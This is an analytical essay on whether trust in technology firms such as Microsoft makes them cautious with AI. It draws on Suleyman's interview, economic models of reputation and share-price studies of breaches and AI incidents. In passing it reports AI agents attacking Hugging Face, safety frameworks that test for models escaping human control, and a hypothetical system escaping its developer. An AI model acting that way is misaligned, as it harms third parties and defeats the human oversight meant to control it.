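# Reputation as a constraint on corporate AI deployment: how long-standing trust in technology firms shapes their safety commitments

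## What does it mean to say that reputation restrains a company's use of AI?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) decide how fast to develop it, whom to sell it to and what to hold back. Laws and rivals shape those decisions, but some executives say reputation does too. They argue that a company customers have trusted for decades will be careful with AI because it wants to keep that trust. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, made this argument in a December 2025 interview with Mishal Husain of Bloomberg.

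Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and later the start-up Inflection AI, before joining Microsoft in 2024. Husain asked him about superintelligence, which he described as AI that outperforms all of humanity at every task. He said Microsoft would not continue developing a system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. He thought this position was new in the industry. When Husain asked whether he was trying to set Microsoft apart, he said that the company had existed for 50 years and that 90% of the firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, relied on it for email, operating systems and everyday office work. "We've got that reputation because the company's been careful," he said, adding that it would continue to be careful.

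Suleyman's argument is that Microsoft was careful, its care won the trust of large firms, that trust now supports an enormous business, and so Microsoft will be careful with AI too. There are two ways to understand that conclusion. Past care might be evidence of character, just as a clean record suggests that a driver will probably drive well tomorrow. Or Microsoft might lose the business if it were careless, which would give even managers who don't value caution a reason to practise it. Suleyman did not separate the two, but only the risk of losing business is a restraint in the strict sense, because it should still constrain the company after the careful people have left.

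The pledge required little of Microsoft when it was made, because the company's contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had barred it from pursuing superintelligence on its own until a few weeks earlier, and Suleyman was still hiring a team to do so. He also told Husain that he saw no sign of AI systems improving themselves or operating autonomously, and that he expected such abilities to emerge within five or perhaps ten years. Events moved faster than he expected, and by September 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers, as Herrera reported in *Microsoft AI chief* (2026).

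Suleyman has kept to his position, saying, "If we can't align it, we should not build it" (*Microsoft AI chief*, International Business Times, 2 December 2026). Aligning a system means making its aims fit human interests. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, calls a stop or a pause "infeasible" and wants the industry to slow down instead.

### The terms

Reputation is what outsiders expect of a company because of its past conduct. A hospital relies on reputation when it lets Microsoft's AI assistant read patient notes because its Microsoft email has never leaked.

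A safety commitment is a public promise to test, restrict, delay or withhold an AI system under stated conditions. Microsoft (2023), for instance, promised that before releasing any new, highly capable model of its own, it would have independent experts attack the model to find its dangers.

Some developers have gathered such promises into a frontier safety policy, a published set of rules for testing their most capable models and acting on dangerous results. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to checking its most advanced models for five dangerous abilities, including helping to make biological weapons and escaping human control, and to pausing work if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

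A safeguard is a limit in a product or its terms of use, such as the age-based access controls that Microsoft describes in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

Legal liability is the duty to pay damages or penalties for harm or for breaking a rule. If a company's chatbot exposes private conversations and a regulator fines the company for the leak, the company incurs legal liability regardless of what its customers think.

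By these definitions Suleyman made a safety commitment, and it appears stricter than Microsoft's written policy. In the interview he said that Microsoft must prove a system will stay under control before continuing work on it. Under the written policy, work continues unless Microsoft identifies a risk that it cannot handle. This difference matters a good deal because nobody yet knows how to supply the proof. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the essay behind the interview, Suleyman (2025) wrote that he had met no developer or safety researcher who could give a reassuring account of how to contain such a system.

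Microsoft also assesses its own compliance. Its specialists, who work independently of the team that built the model, decide whether to involve outside experts in the tests. The position was also somewhat less novel than Suleyman suggested, since the company traces its framework to voluntary commitments that it and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024.

### Developers and the businesses that build on them

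A developer trains a model, and other businesses, often called deployers, use it in products they sell or in their own offices. A bank's customer-service chatbot may run on a model that the bank did not train and cannot inspect. Microsoft is both a developer and a deployer. It trains its own models under the name MAI, holds a licence until 2032 to everything OpenAI builds, and supplies AI to companies that make their own applications with it.

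In its guidance for cloud customers, Microsoft assigns them much of the responsibility. Customers who build applications on its platform are responsible for the model they choose, the instructions they give it, any further training and the application's safety systems. Those who buy finished AI software must still train their users and make sure someone reviews the output. A separate code of conduct sets requirements for every customer of Microsoft's business AI services.

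A patient who gets bad advice from a clinic's chatbot may blame the clinic, the developer or AI in general. When people blame AI in general, developers have a shared reputation, meaning that one careless firm's failure can damage trust in the whole industry, including careful firms.

The division also limits what a developer's promise covers. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a set of rules for how its models should behave. The code applies to Microsoft's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*), so it would not cover a Microsoft product that ran on an OpenAI model.

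### Whose trust matters

Microsoft's *Trust Code*, its standards of conduct for staff, says that the company needs the trust of customers, governments, investors, partners, representatives and its own employees. These groups can withhold very different things from the company if they stop trusting it.

Consumers can withhold their subscriptions, their attention and the personal information that makes an assistant useful. A single consumer matters little to the company, so consumers have influence only when many leave at once. Business customers can decline to renew a contract, or keep it and refuse to give AI access to their sensitive data. One large account may be worth more than thousands of private subscribers, though a firm that has run its email and documents on one supplier's software for twenty years cannot switch quickly.

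Employees can put pressure on a company by resigning and speaking out. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Herrera describes the resignation as part of several days of upheaval in the industry. Skilled researchers are scarce enough that losing them hurts a company. Husain put it to Suleyman that Meta had offered some of them packages of $100 million to $200 million. But offers that large can also work against caution, since a researcher may leave a careful company for one that pays more or moves faster.

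Investors can withhold capital or sell their shares, which makes new capital more expensive. It is uncertain whether they reward caution. In a note beside the interview, Bloomberg cited an industry observer who thought Suleyman's approach might clash with Microsoft's need to justify its spending on AI.

Governments can withhold contracts and co-operation, so developers have reason to court them. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let American and British government bodies test their models before release, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Unlike the other audiences, governments can also force companies to act. The harm is reputational when a ministry stops buying a company's software because it no longer trusts the company, whereas a regulator's fine is a legal liability.

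Third parties are people harmed by a product they neither bought nor sold, such as someone whose voice a fraudster clones with an AI tool. They have nothing to withhold from the developer, so they can punish it only if a customer, employee, investor or government takes up their cause. This is a problem for Suleyman's argument in particular, because a system that escaped control would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from Microsoft.

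### Four links in the argument

For reputation to restrain a company, four things have to be true together:

1. Trust earns the company money.
2. Outsiders notice failures and blame the right firm.
3. The loss that the company expects from a failure exceeds what it gains from haste.
4. Managers act on that comparison.

Each is a factual claim, and each could hold for one kind of failure and not for another.

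Trust earns a company money if it brings a price premium, the extra profit the company makes because buyers trust it. Microsoft calls trust "a key adoption enabler" for AI, but we would expect a seller to believe that. Buyers paying more for the careful product, or choosing it over an equally capable rival, would be better evidence. Suleyman's figure of 90% is weaker support than it looks, since large firms may stay with Microsoft because they trust it or because moving is expensive. Customers who cannot easily leave put little pressure on a company. The same issue arises among AI companies. Bloomberg quotes its columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote that OpenAI was "gambling on being harder to quit".

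In the interview, Husain raised a case that bears on whether outsiders notice failures and whom they blame, the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft had at first said it had no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people or that the Israeli government had broken its terms. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that the military might be using the services for mass surveillance of Palestinians, and in September Microsoft disabled some of those services. Suleyman said the company was "very grateful" for the reporting and had acted as soon as it knew. A legal complaint in Ireland alleges that Microsoft's data centres still host applications for monitoring Palestinians.

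A newspaper exposed the problem after the company had reported no evidence of one, and the conduct at issue was a customer's. In this case the blame reached the supplier, but it might easily not have if the reporters had been less persistent.

A dangerous experiment inside a laboratory is even harder to see, because it has no customers and the public learns of it only if someone talks. Suleyman seems to accept this. In September 2026 he called on developers to tell "responsible third parties", meaning outside evaluators, how capable their models are. Herrera reports that Suleyman also listed obstacles. The industry would have to find a neutral evaluator, define what evaluation inside a company involves, set a date and settle the details with regulators.

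The reputational penalty is the future profit a company loses because customers, lenders, staff or partners trust it less. It does not include fines or damages. A manager has to weigh this penalty, adjusted for the chance that a failure happens and comes to light, against the profit from releasing sooner. Caution may not always win. In his essay, Suleyman describes "immense competitive pressure" and a collective action problem, in which developers of less safe systems may advance faster and operate more freely. If a company would lose the market to a rival by being late, releasing sooner could be worth most of its business.

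Even when caution benefits a company, someone has to choose it. Microsoft's *Trust Code* (2022) tells employees never to trade the company's reputation for a short-term gain, but an instruction is poor evidence of what people do when a launch date is near. The company does have a review process through which concerns about reputation could affect decisions. Microsoft reports that from July 2025 to June 2026 it supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses of AI and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Those totals measure effort, but they don't show whether reputation changed any decision. A case in which managers gave up revenue and recorded the company's reputation as the reason would settle the question.

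Even then, one would have to rule out other reasons for the same decision, such as sincere conviction or fear of a lawsuit. Suleyman's own career shows the difficulty. He told Husain that when the Biden White House sought voluntary commitments from AI companies, he was running Inflection and pushed the other firms to join. Inflection was a new firm whose main business began with generative AI, and it had no 50-year record to protect. Microsoft's apparent caution may therefore come partly from Suleyman himself.

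### Reliable software and dangerous technology

The record Suleyman cited is in email, operating systems and office software. Firms trust Microsoft with these because the products mostly work and the company repairs them when they fail. This is a reputation for reliability, which buyers test by using the products every working day.

Restraint with a dangerous technology means being willing to leave a profitable product unbuilt or unsold, which is a different quality from reliability. Outsiders can rarely observe it, because a product that a company quietly abandons looks the same to them as one it never thought of. Neither quality implies the other. A company with faultless email could still rush a hazardous model to market, and a young laboratory with frequent outages could hold one back for a year. Reliability might even push a company towards release if customers have come to expect new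 features on schedule.

Microsoft's record with older software is some evidence of how it will handle ordinary AI failures, such as leaked documents or an assistant that deletes the wrong files. The skills that kept email running are relevant to these failures, and the same customers would notice them. The record is much weaker evidence about what Microsoft calls loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, because nothing comparable happened in its fifty years of selling software. The risk of losing customers might still restrain Microsoft there, but only if customers who chose it for its dependable software would also leave over recklessness in a research laboratory. We can't infer from their past purchases whether they would.

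A reputation for restraint needs separate evidence, and Microsoft has only begun to publish rules that outsiders could check its conduct against. Its draft code of conduct bars MAI models from offensive hacking and from trying to evade human oversight. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company was not yet training its models on these principles in September 2026 and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

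## When does a good name make caution profitable?

Customers often can't judge a product until they have paid for it, and some qualities, such as how thoroughly a company tested an AI model, may stay hidden for years. A seller can therefore profit by charging for careful work and doing careless work. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what would stop a firm from doing this if courts didn't enforce its promises and its managers didn't value honesty.

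They began with a perfectly competitive market, where the price falls until it only just covers the cost of production. A firm that sells good work at that price earns no extra profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It does better to cheat once and move to another trade. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for anything above the lowest quality, so nobody makes the better product, even though people would buy it if they could trust the seller.

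A price above cost gives a firm a reason to keep its promises about quality. An honest firm earns the premium year after year, but loses it if customers catch it cutting quality. Klein and Leffler showed that the firm will keep its promise as long as the present value of future premiums exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. They credited Adam Smith with an early version of the idea, since he had attributed goldsmiths' high wages partly to the precious metals customers entrusted to them.

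A higher price can keep a firm honest even though it also makes cheating more lucrative, because a cheat collects the premium only once while an honest firm collects it every year. At a real interest rate of 5%, a high enough premium will deter cheating unless cheating would let the firm increase its output more than twentyfold.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, argued that the premium also repays firms for what they spent on building a reputation. A new firm has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until customers learn their quality, and it recovers that loss later through the premium.

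*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980, working-paper version) gives a formula for the smallest price premium needed to keep a firm from cutting quality. The premium must at least equal the interest rate times the cost the firm would save by dropping to the lowest quality on the market. If good work costs 100 more than the worst work and the interest rate is 10%, the premium must be at least 10 per period. In this model, a legal minimum standard makes reputation more effective because it raises the lowest quality, so firms save less by cheating and a smaller premium is enough to deter them.

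### The condition

Klein and Leffler assumed that every customer learns when a firm cheats and leaves for good. AI companies face weaker discipline, so we need a version of their model in which cheating can stay hidden and customers can come back.

Suppose a company earns a price premium of π every year and can save an amount *s* this year by skipping a safety measure. Customers discover the lapse with probability *p*, and the company then loses a share λ of its premium in every later year. The company weights next year's profit by δ, between 0 and 1, relative to this year's.

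Next year's premium is worth δπ today, the following year's is worth δ²π, and so on. These terms add up to δπ/(1 − δ). The company loses a share λ of that sum with probability *p*, so taking care is profitable when

*s* ≤ *p*λδπ/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the expected reputational penalty. Setting *p* and λ to 1 gives Klein and Leffler's assumptions. If we also write δ as 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the interest rate, we get Shapiro's formula.

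A hypothetical company earns a premium of 100 a year and has a δ of 0.9, so its future premiums are worth 900 today. If it skips a safety measure, there is a one-in-five chance of discovery, which would cost it 30% of that value, or 270. The expected loss is 54. With the same reputation, the company will therefore pay for a safety measure that costs 40 but skip one that costs 80.

Now suppose the company enters a race. It expects a rival to take the market within a few years unless it moves quickly, so it cares much less about later profits, and δ falls to 0.6. Its future premiums are now worth 150, and the expected loss from skipping care falls to 9, even though customers trust the company as much as before. Managers who expect to leave soon could also lower δ, even without a race.

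| Change to the example | Expected loss | Does skipping a measure that costs 40 pay? | Does skipping one that costs 80 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | No | Yes |
| A race cuts δ to 0.6 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| The same race, but discovery is certain | 45 | No | Yes |
| Customers find it hard to leave, so λ is 0.1 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| The premium starts to fall only in the fifth year | 35 | Yes | Yes |

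Delay and secrecy matter a lot for AI. Shapiro showed that both raise the premium needed to keep a firm honest, and he gave safety features as an example of something buyers may be unable to assess even after purchase. In his model, if buyers miss the true quality 80% of the time, the necessary premium is five times as large as when they always detect it. A customer who uses an AI model to summarise email cannot tell whether its developer tested it for help with biological weapons. If the developer skips the test and nothing goes wrong, *p*, the chance that buyers find out, is close to zero.

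The loss is also capped. Even if discovery were certain and every customer stopped paying the premium, the invented company would lose 900, no matter how much the failure harmed other people.

The numbers are only an illustration. Studies of past scandals can give some idea of λ, but *p* and δ are much harder to observe from outside.

### Does a long record strengthen the incentive?

Suleyman's argument relies on Microsoft having more to lose than most. Microsoft had a long record and a large, trusted business before it offered generative AI products. A newcomer whose main business began with generative AI has fewer customers to disappoint. If we double the premium in the example to 200, the expected loss rises to 108, and the company no longer wants to skip the measure that costs 80.

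This works only if the cost of care stays the same as the company grows. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs roughly the same whether a thousand or a hundred million people will use it, so a large company does have a stronger incentive to do it. But the profit from launching three months earlier grows with the number of customers waiting. If the saving doubles to 160 along with the premium, the larger company is just as tempted to launch early as the smaller one.

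Most of an established company's premium also comes from older products, so for caution to be profitable, an AI failure has to damage trust in those products as well. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, extended Klein and Leffler's model to firms that sell several products. He found that a firm can use its reputation in one market to vouch for a product in another only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. A likely reason is that competition reduces each product's premium to the minimum needed to deter the firm from cutting that product's quality, so no premium is left over to guarantee the quality of another. Microsoft's office software is closer to a monopoly than most products are, which helps Suleyman's case, but the same market power makes it hard for customers to leave, which lowers λ.

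In another group of models, new firms have the stronger incentive. The economist Bengt Holmström studied a manager whose employers can see her results but not her ability or effort. Early in her career she works hard, because good results make her look able. After many years employers know roughly how able she is, so another good year does little to change their opinion and she has less reason to work hard. The argument also applies to firms and their customers.

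An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a careful company has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a visible failure, and a careless one has a 60% chance. Customers who think a new company is equally likely to be either will put the chance that it is careful at 60% after a clean year and 20% after a failure, a gap of 40 percentage points. If they are already 99% confident that an older company is careful, a clean year leaves them at just over 99% and a failure at about 96%, because they put the failure down to bad luck. The older company has a bigger premium, but its smaller λ can outweigh that.

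Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* describes a market with competent firms, which can choose to make an effort, and inept firms, which can't. Customers see only noisy evidence of effort, and competent firms work hard to avoid being mistaken for inept ones. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this differs a little from Holmström's account, in which people try both to stand apart from the less able and to pass for the more able.

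In Mailath and Samuelson's model, firms occasionally leave the market and new owners take over their names, so customers can never be sure who owns a name. This doubt gives competent firms a reason to keep working hard. Inept owners profit by buying an excellent reputation and depleting it. A company that changes its leadership but keeps its brand poses a similar problem for anyone who relies on its record.

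Competition can also keep a proven firm making an effort, provided customers can switch freely and will leave after one disappointment, but Microsoft's customers can't easily switch.

Whether trusted firms become less careful also depends on the kind of news that reaches customers. In Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn's model in *Reputation for Quality* (2013), if customers learn mainly from breakthroughs that only a good firm could produce, a firm with a high reputation invests less because another breakthrough would add little to it. If they learn from breakdowns that only a bad firm could suffer, the incentive to invest grows with reputation, because a single breakdown destroys all of it. In the example above, if customers believed that a careful company never fails, one failure would cut their confidence that the company is careful from 99% to zero.

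This seems to me the best defence of the "more to lose" argument, and it helps show where the argument applies. Customers will probably forgive an established company for outages and chatbots that give wrong answers, because careful companies have those too. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would be much closer to a failure that customers think no careful company could have. A long record could be a strong safeguard against such an escape, if the company expected the public to find out before it was too late to matter.

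Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) found in *Tempting the Agent* that a better reputation can also make cheating more tempting. In their model of AI agents that sell services online, customers entrust more business and money to agents with better reputations. An honest agent earns a fee on that business in every period, while a dishonest one takes a large share of the money once and then starts again with a poor reputation.

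In the simplest version of the model, reputation changes very slowly and the agent posts no deposit it could forfeit. The temptation then grows with reputation if the share the agent can steal exceeds *f*/(1 − δ), where *f* is the fee as a share of the business and δ is again the weight on the next period. With the 6% fee and 70% stealable share used in the paper's numerical illustrations, more reputation increases the temptation when δ is 0.9 and reduces it when δ is 0.95. An increase doesn't mean that cheating pays, since the temptation may start from a very low level.

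The result doesn't transfer directly to large companies such as Microsoft, which can't abandon one identity and create another as easily as these agents can. But part of the mechanism still applies. Customers give a trusted company access to more of their documents, messages and money, which increases what it could gain by misusing them, so reputation raises *s* as well as π. Gatta and colleagues also found that, other things equal, an agent is more tempted to cheat if it would keep part of its old record afterwards than if it would have to start from nothing. An established company is in the first position if it expects its customers to forgive it.

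### When companies share a reputation

So far, the company at fault has been assumed to bear the whole loss. Klein and Leffler noted that this assumption fails if customers can't tell which firm made a bad product, because every firm in the industry then loses some sales. AI developers are in this position if they share a reputation.

In the first example, suppose instead that ten equal companies share one reputation, so a failure at any of them cuts all ten premiums by 3% rather than cutting the premium of the company at fault by 30%. The industry's expected loss is still 54, but a company that skips care saves 40 and expects to lose only 5.4, so skipping care is profitable. This is free riding, because the company keeps the whole saving while its rivals bear most of the expected loss.

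The careful companies also have less reason to stay careful, because a rival's scandal may destroy the premium they are protecting. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-five chance that such a scandal will wipe out a company's premium, whatever the company does. The effective weight on next year's premium then falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Even if the company would bear the full 30% loss from its own failure, its expected loss drops from 54 to about 15.

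*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Jean Tirole, 1996) models how a group's reputation develops over time. In the model, outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge members by how the group has behaved. New members can therefore suffer for the misconduct of former members. If outsiders distrust them anyway, good behaviour earns them little, so they may behave badly and confirm the distrust, which can persist long after its original cause has gone.

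A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to watch each other. A company with half the market bears about half of the collective loss, so it may gain from industry standards, joint testing or even regulation that binds its smaller rivals. However, it would gain even more if its rivals paid for these measures and it contributed nothing. A clear public record of which company caused which failure addresses the problem more directly, because the loss then falls on the company responsible.

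### Models of AI companies

Few economists have applied these ideas to AI developers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the developer, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns.

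Tsoy found that the developer may invest less in safety than would maximise the combined profits of the developer and the agencies. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it receives only the part of that benefit it can negotiate in fees. The agencies would sometimes gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they don't because each bargains separately.

The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, and it ignores the rivals' losses when it decides what to spend. This may not be too much from the public's point of view, since Tsoy's main measures leave out the harm that accidents do to consumers. But more competition can reduce total safety spending, because it also shrinks each agency's profit.

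The main model assumes that accidents harm only the agencies, and that the developer loses no reputation and owes no damages. This is almost the reverse of what Suleyman describes, so we can't use the model to judge whether his argument is right. It better describes cases where the public blames the business that used an AI model and overlooks the company that built it. The developer then still has some reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a safer AI model, but that reason may be too weak. Tsoy reports that the results are similar if the developer is liable for accidents.

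Tsoy's results have two other important limits. The main model has a single developer, so an agency can't move to a safer competitor. He also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic output or bad advice. We can't use his results to predict how much a developer would spend on keeping a system under human control.

In Tsoy's model, businesses automatically bear the cost of accidents. In reality, somebody has to tell customers which products are unsafe, and two studies from 2025 examine whether the press can do that. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates developers choosing between safe and unsafe products and users deciding whether to adopt them. Safe products cost more to make. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, pay for reports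 from a reliable news outlet, or follow a free outlet that guesses at random. Over time, people copy whichever strategies earn more.

A developer gains more from being safe when users follow a more accurate outlet. The developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product. If every user followed an outlet that was right 90% of the time, a safe developer would win 90% of users and an unsafe one 10%, so safety would be worth 0.32 per user. If the outlet were right only 60% of the time, safety would be worth 0.08 per user, and many developers would do better by being unsafe.

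Reporting alone was often enough to sustain safe products in the simulations. It failed when reports were too unreliable, or when good journalism or safe development cost too much. Once most products were safe, users could stop paying for reliable news and adopt every product, which let unsafe developers return and exploit them. Good reporting then became valuable again, and the cycle restarted.

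The outcome also depended on the initial mix of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million mixes, and 38.6% of them ended with only unsafe products and no users. In a separate version with smaller populations, where people occasionally tried a new strategy at random, the simulated market could recover from that state. Real markets might recover in the same way, but the model doesn't estimate how much harm would occur first.

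Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added regulators and treated journalists as self-interested. In their model, accurate reporting on developers could replace regulation, but journalists investigate only if accuracy earns them enough. Suppose all users follow an outlet's advice, and an outlet that doesn't investigate is wrong half the time. Investigating is then worthwhile only if the reward for being right plus the penalty for being wrong is more than twice the cost of the investigation. When accuracy earned too little, honest reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

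In this model, an investigation always reveals the truth about a developer, but real journalists would struggle to find out that a laboratory had skipped a test.

Both media models also consider only harm to users, who avoid an unsafe product to protect themselves. If a product endangered only third parties, accurate reporting would not give users that reason to drop it.

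## Do technology companies pay when they break trust?

Reputation restrains a company only if the company makes money from being trusted and loses money when it breaks that trust. Economists have measured the financial gains from trust most cleanly on eBay, where anyone can read a seller's record and buyers can find another seller in seconds.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name and the other under a new name. The goods and service were the same, so only the seller's track record differed. Buyers were willing to pay more to the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. The dealer's costs didn't depend on the name he used, so the difference was almost entirely a price premium.

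In a further experiment the dealer sold only under new names, some of which had one or two bad ratings. The 2003 version of the paper reports the unexpected result that the bad ratings didn't lower his prices. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked ordinary eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction. A seller's sales typically grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. Later negative ratings did far less damage.

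These results may be compatible, since one study measured prices and the other measured sales. The postcard dealer's new names also had few good ratings to spoil. If that explains the difference, a first failure would do the most damage when it breaks a clean record, as in the models where customers learn from breakdowns. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers about to leave eBay received bad ratings more often than they had over their careers. We would expect this of sellers who no longer care about next year's profit, but sellers whose businesses were failing for other reasons would show much the same pattern.

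eBay is close to the best case for reputation. Microsoft's business customers can't switch in seconds, and they have no public score to consult. The 8.1% shows that a good record can earn money, but it is a poor guide to how much a good record earns an AI developer.

### How an event study works

Researchers usually use a large company's share price to find out what a failure costs it. An event study measures how far that price departs from its expected path when news breaks.

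Suppose a company's shares normally rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. In the three days around the news of a data breach, the market rises by 1% but the shares fall by 0.8%. The gap of two percentage points between the expected and actual change is the abnormal return. If the company was worth $50 billion, the estimated loss from the breach is $1 billion.

Some of that $1 billion has nothing to do with trust. If investors expect $300 million in fines and damages and $100 million in repairs, the reputational penalty is at most the remaining $600 million. Economists have used the same subtraction to estimate reputational penalties for fraud and pollution.

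Researchers have to choose which days to count when they measure how share prices react to news. Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, worked out each share's normal movements from the period between 250 and 50 days before the news. They then measured its movements over the five days on either side of the news, in case word leaked early or investors reacted late. A longer window captures more of the reaction but also more unrelated news, such as a profit warning in the same week.

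Measuring share prices over a few days also misses slow losses. A hospital group may decide to leave its software supplier when the contract ends in three years, but the supplier's share price will fall this week only if investors guess that the group will leave.

Studies based on share prices leave out companies that have none, which is a serious gap for AI. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 in which AI systems contributed to harm. In 6,771 of them, no company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had provided or deployed the system. Many of these incidents involved no identifiable company, for example when the perpetrator was an anonymous fraudster. But the group also includes OpenAI's incidents, which outnumber those of every registered company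 except Alphabet, Google's parent.

The benchmark can also distort the measured loss. The consultancy Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) discusses the chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD will rise too, making Intel's loss relative to the index look larger than it was. For AI developers, a study could easily understate the loss instead. If one developer's failure damages trust in all of them, the index will fall along with the shares of the company at fault, and that company's loss will look smaller than it was.

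### Software flaws and stolen data

Telang and Wattal applied the method to software makers in *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*. The version they published in 2007 covers 147 press and industry reports of security flaws from 1999 to 2004. A maker's shares lost about 0.6% on average when a flaw came to light. The loss was larger for small makers, makers in competitive markets and makers with no fix ready.

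In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) studied attacks between 2005 and 2017. The average company lost 1.1% of its market value when attackers took customers' personal data. When the stolen data was financial, sales growth also slowed at large companies and retailers. Attacks that did not take consumers' financial information seemed to have little effect.

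The published version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021), compares shareholders' losses with the attack's out-of-pocket costs. When attackers took personal financial information, the losses were much larger than those costs, and the gap was wider where sales growth fell more. This is the best evidence here that shareholders lose more than the out-of-pocket costs, and that customers are part of the reason. The paper also includes a model in which everyone already knows how exposed a company is, so a successful attack is treated as bad luck and doesn't change the company's reputation. Since real companies did lose value, outsiders had probably learned that the risk was greater, or the management worse, than they had thought.

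Cardiff University's *Investors’ Reaction to Cyber-attacks* gives a similar figure for large American companies from March 2004 to December 2019. Their shares lost 0.88% against those of their peers on the day after the announcement of a cyber-attack.

Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) found in *Hacking corporate reputations* that share prices fell by 1% to 1.5% around data breaches, and by about as much around 2,700 other events that had damaged companies' reputations. Surveys showed weaker brands after a breach, and companies lost customers faster after the other events. After breaches, companies tried to repair the damage by improving their computer security and giving an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years. They raised wages, by up to $1,200 per worker, only when a breach had exposed employees' records.

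The charity complicates the argument that reputation makes companies careful. It may win back goodwill, but it doesn't make any product safer, and a company that expects to restore its reputation through charity has less reason to protect it.

Makridis (2021), in *Do data breaches damage reputation?*, reached a very different result. He studied 45 companies from 2002 to 2018 and used the estimated value of each company's reputation, whereas the other studies used share prices. That value rose by 26% to 29% after an average breach. It fell only after the largest and most prominent breaches, by 5% to 9%. The Washington think tank FDD (2020) had attributed such increases to media exposure, which makes a company's name more familiar.

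Customers are unlikely to trust a company a quarter more because somebody stole their data, but a measure that increases with fame will rise whenever a company is in the news. Share prices can exaggerate a loss of trust, because they fall when investors expect fines or higher security spending, even if every customer stays. The studies also cover different failures, from a flaw that the maker fixes the same day to the theft of card numbers, but they agree fairly well that serious failures that affect consumers do the most damage.

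For a company worth $1 trillion, a typical loss of 1.1% is $11 billion. If the company sees a one-in-five chance that a lapse will come to light, its expected loss is $2.2 billion. That would pay for many safety tests, but it wouldn't be enough to make the company give up a lead it values at hundreds of billions. Even the $2.2 billion estimate is generous, because part of the $11 billion is expected fines and the averages come mostly from much smaller companies. These studies can't be used to estimate the chance of exposure, because they include only failures that became public.

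### When the failure involves AI

Alphabet's shares fell sharply in February 2023 after its chatbot Bard made a factual error at launch, but few event studies cover larger samples of AI failures. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, collected 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Investors reacted most strongly to inaccurate results, followed by safety problems, privacy breaches and unfair treatment.

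That ranking probably reflects who is harmed. An inaccurate product is a nuisance to the customer who bought it, while an unfair one, such as a hiring tool that marks down older applicants, mostly harms people who never chose it.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21% across five American companies, about twenty times the usual figure for a data breach. With so few companies, one in unrelated trouble could produce most of the result, so the figure deserves very little weight. The study also found that the wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, which is at least plausible as damage to a shared reputation.

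Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026), whose research Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk, presumably because investors had allowed for it. This suggests that a company can reduce its loss by adding a sentence to its annual report, without changing the product. Allmendinger and colleagues compared companies' filings before and after 1,901 incidents and found that only 23 of the incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

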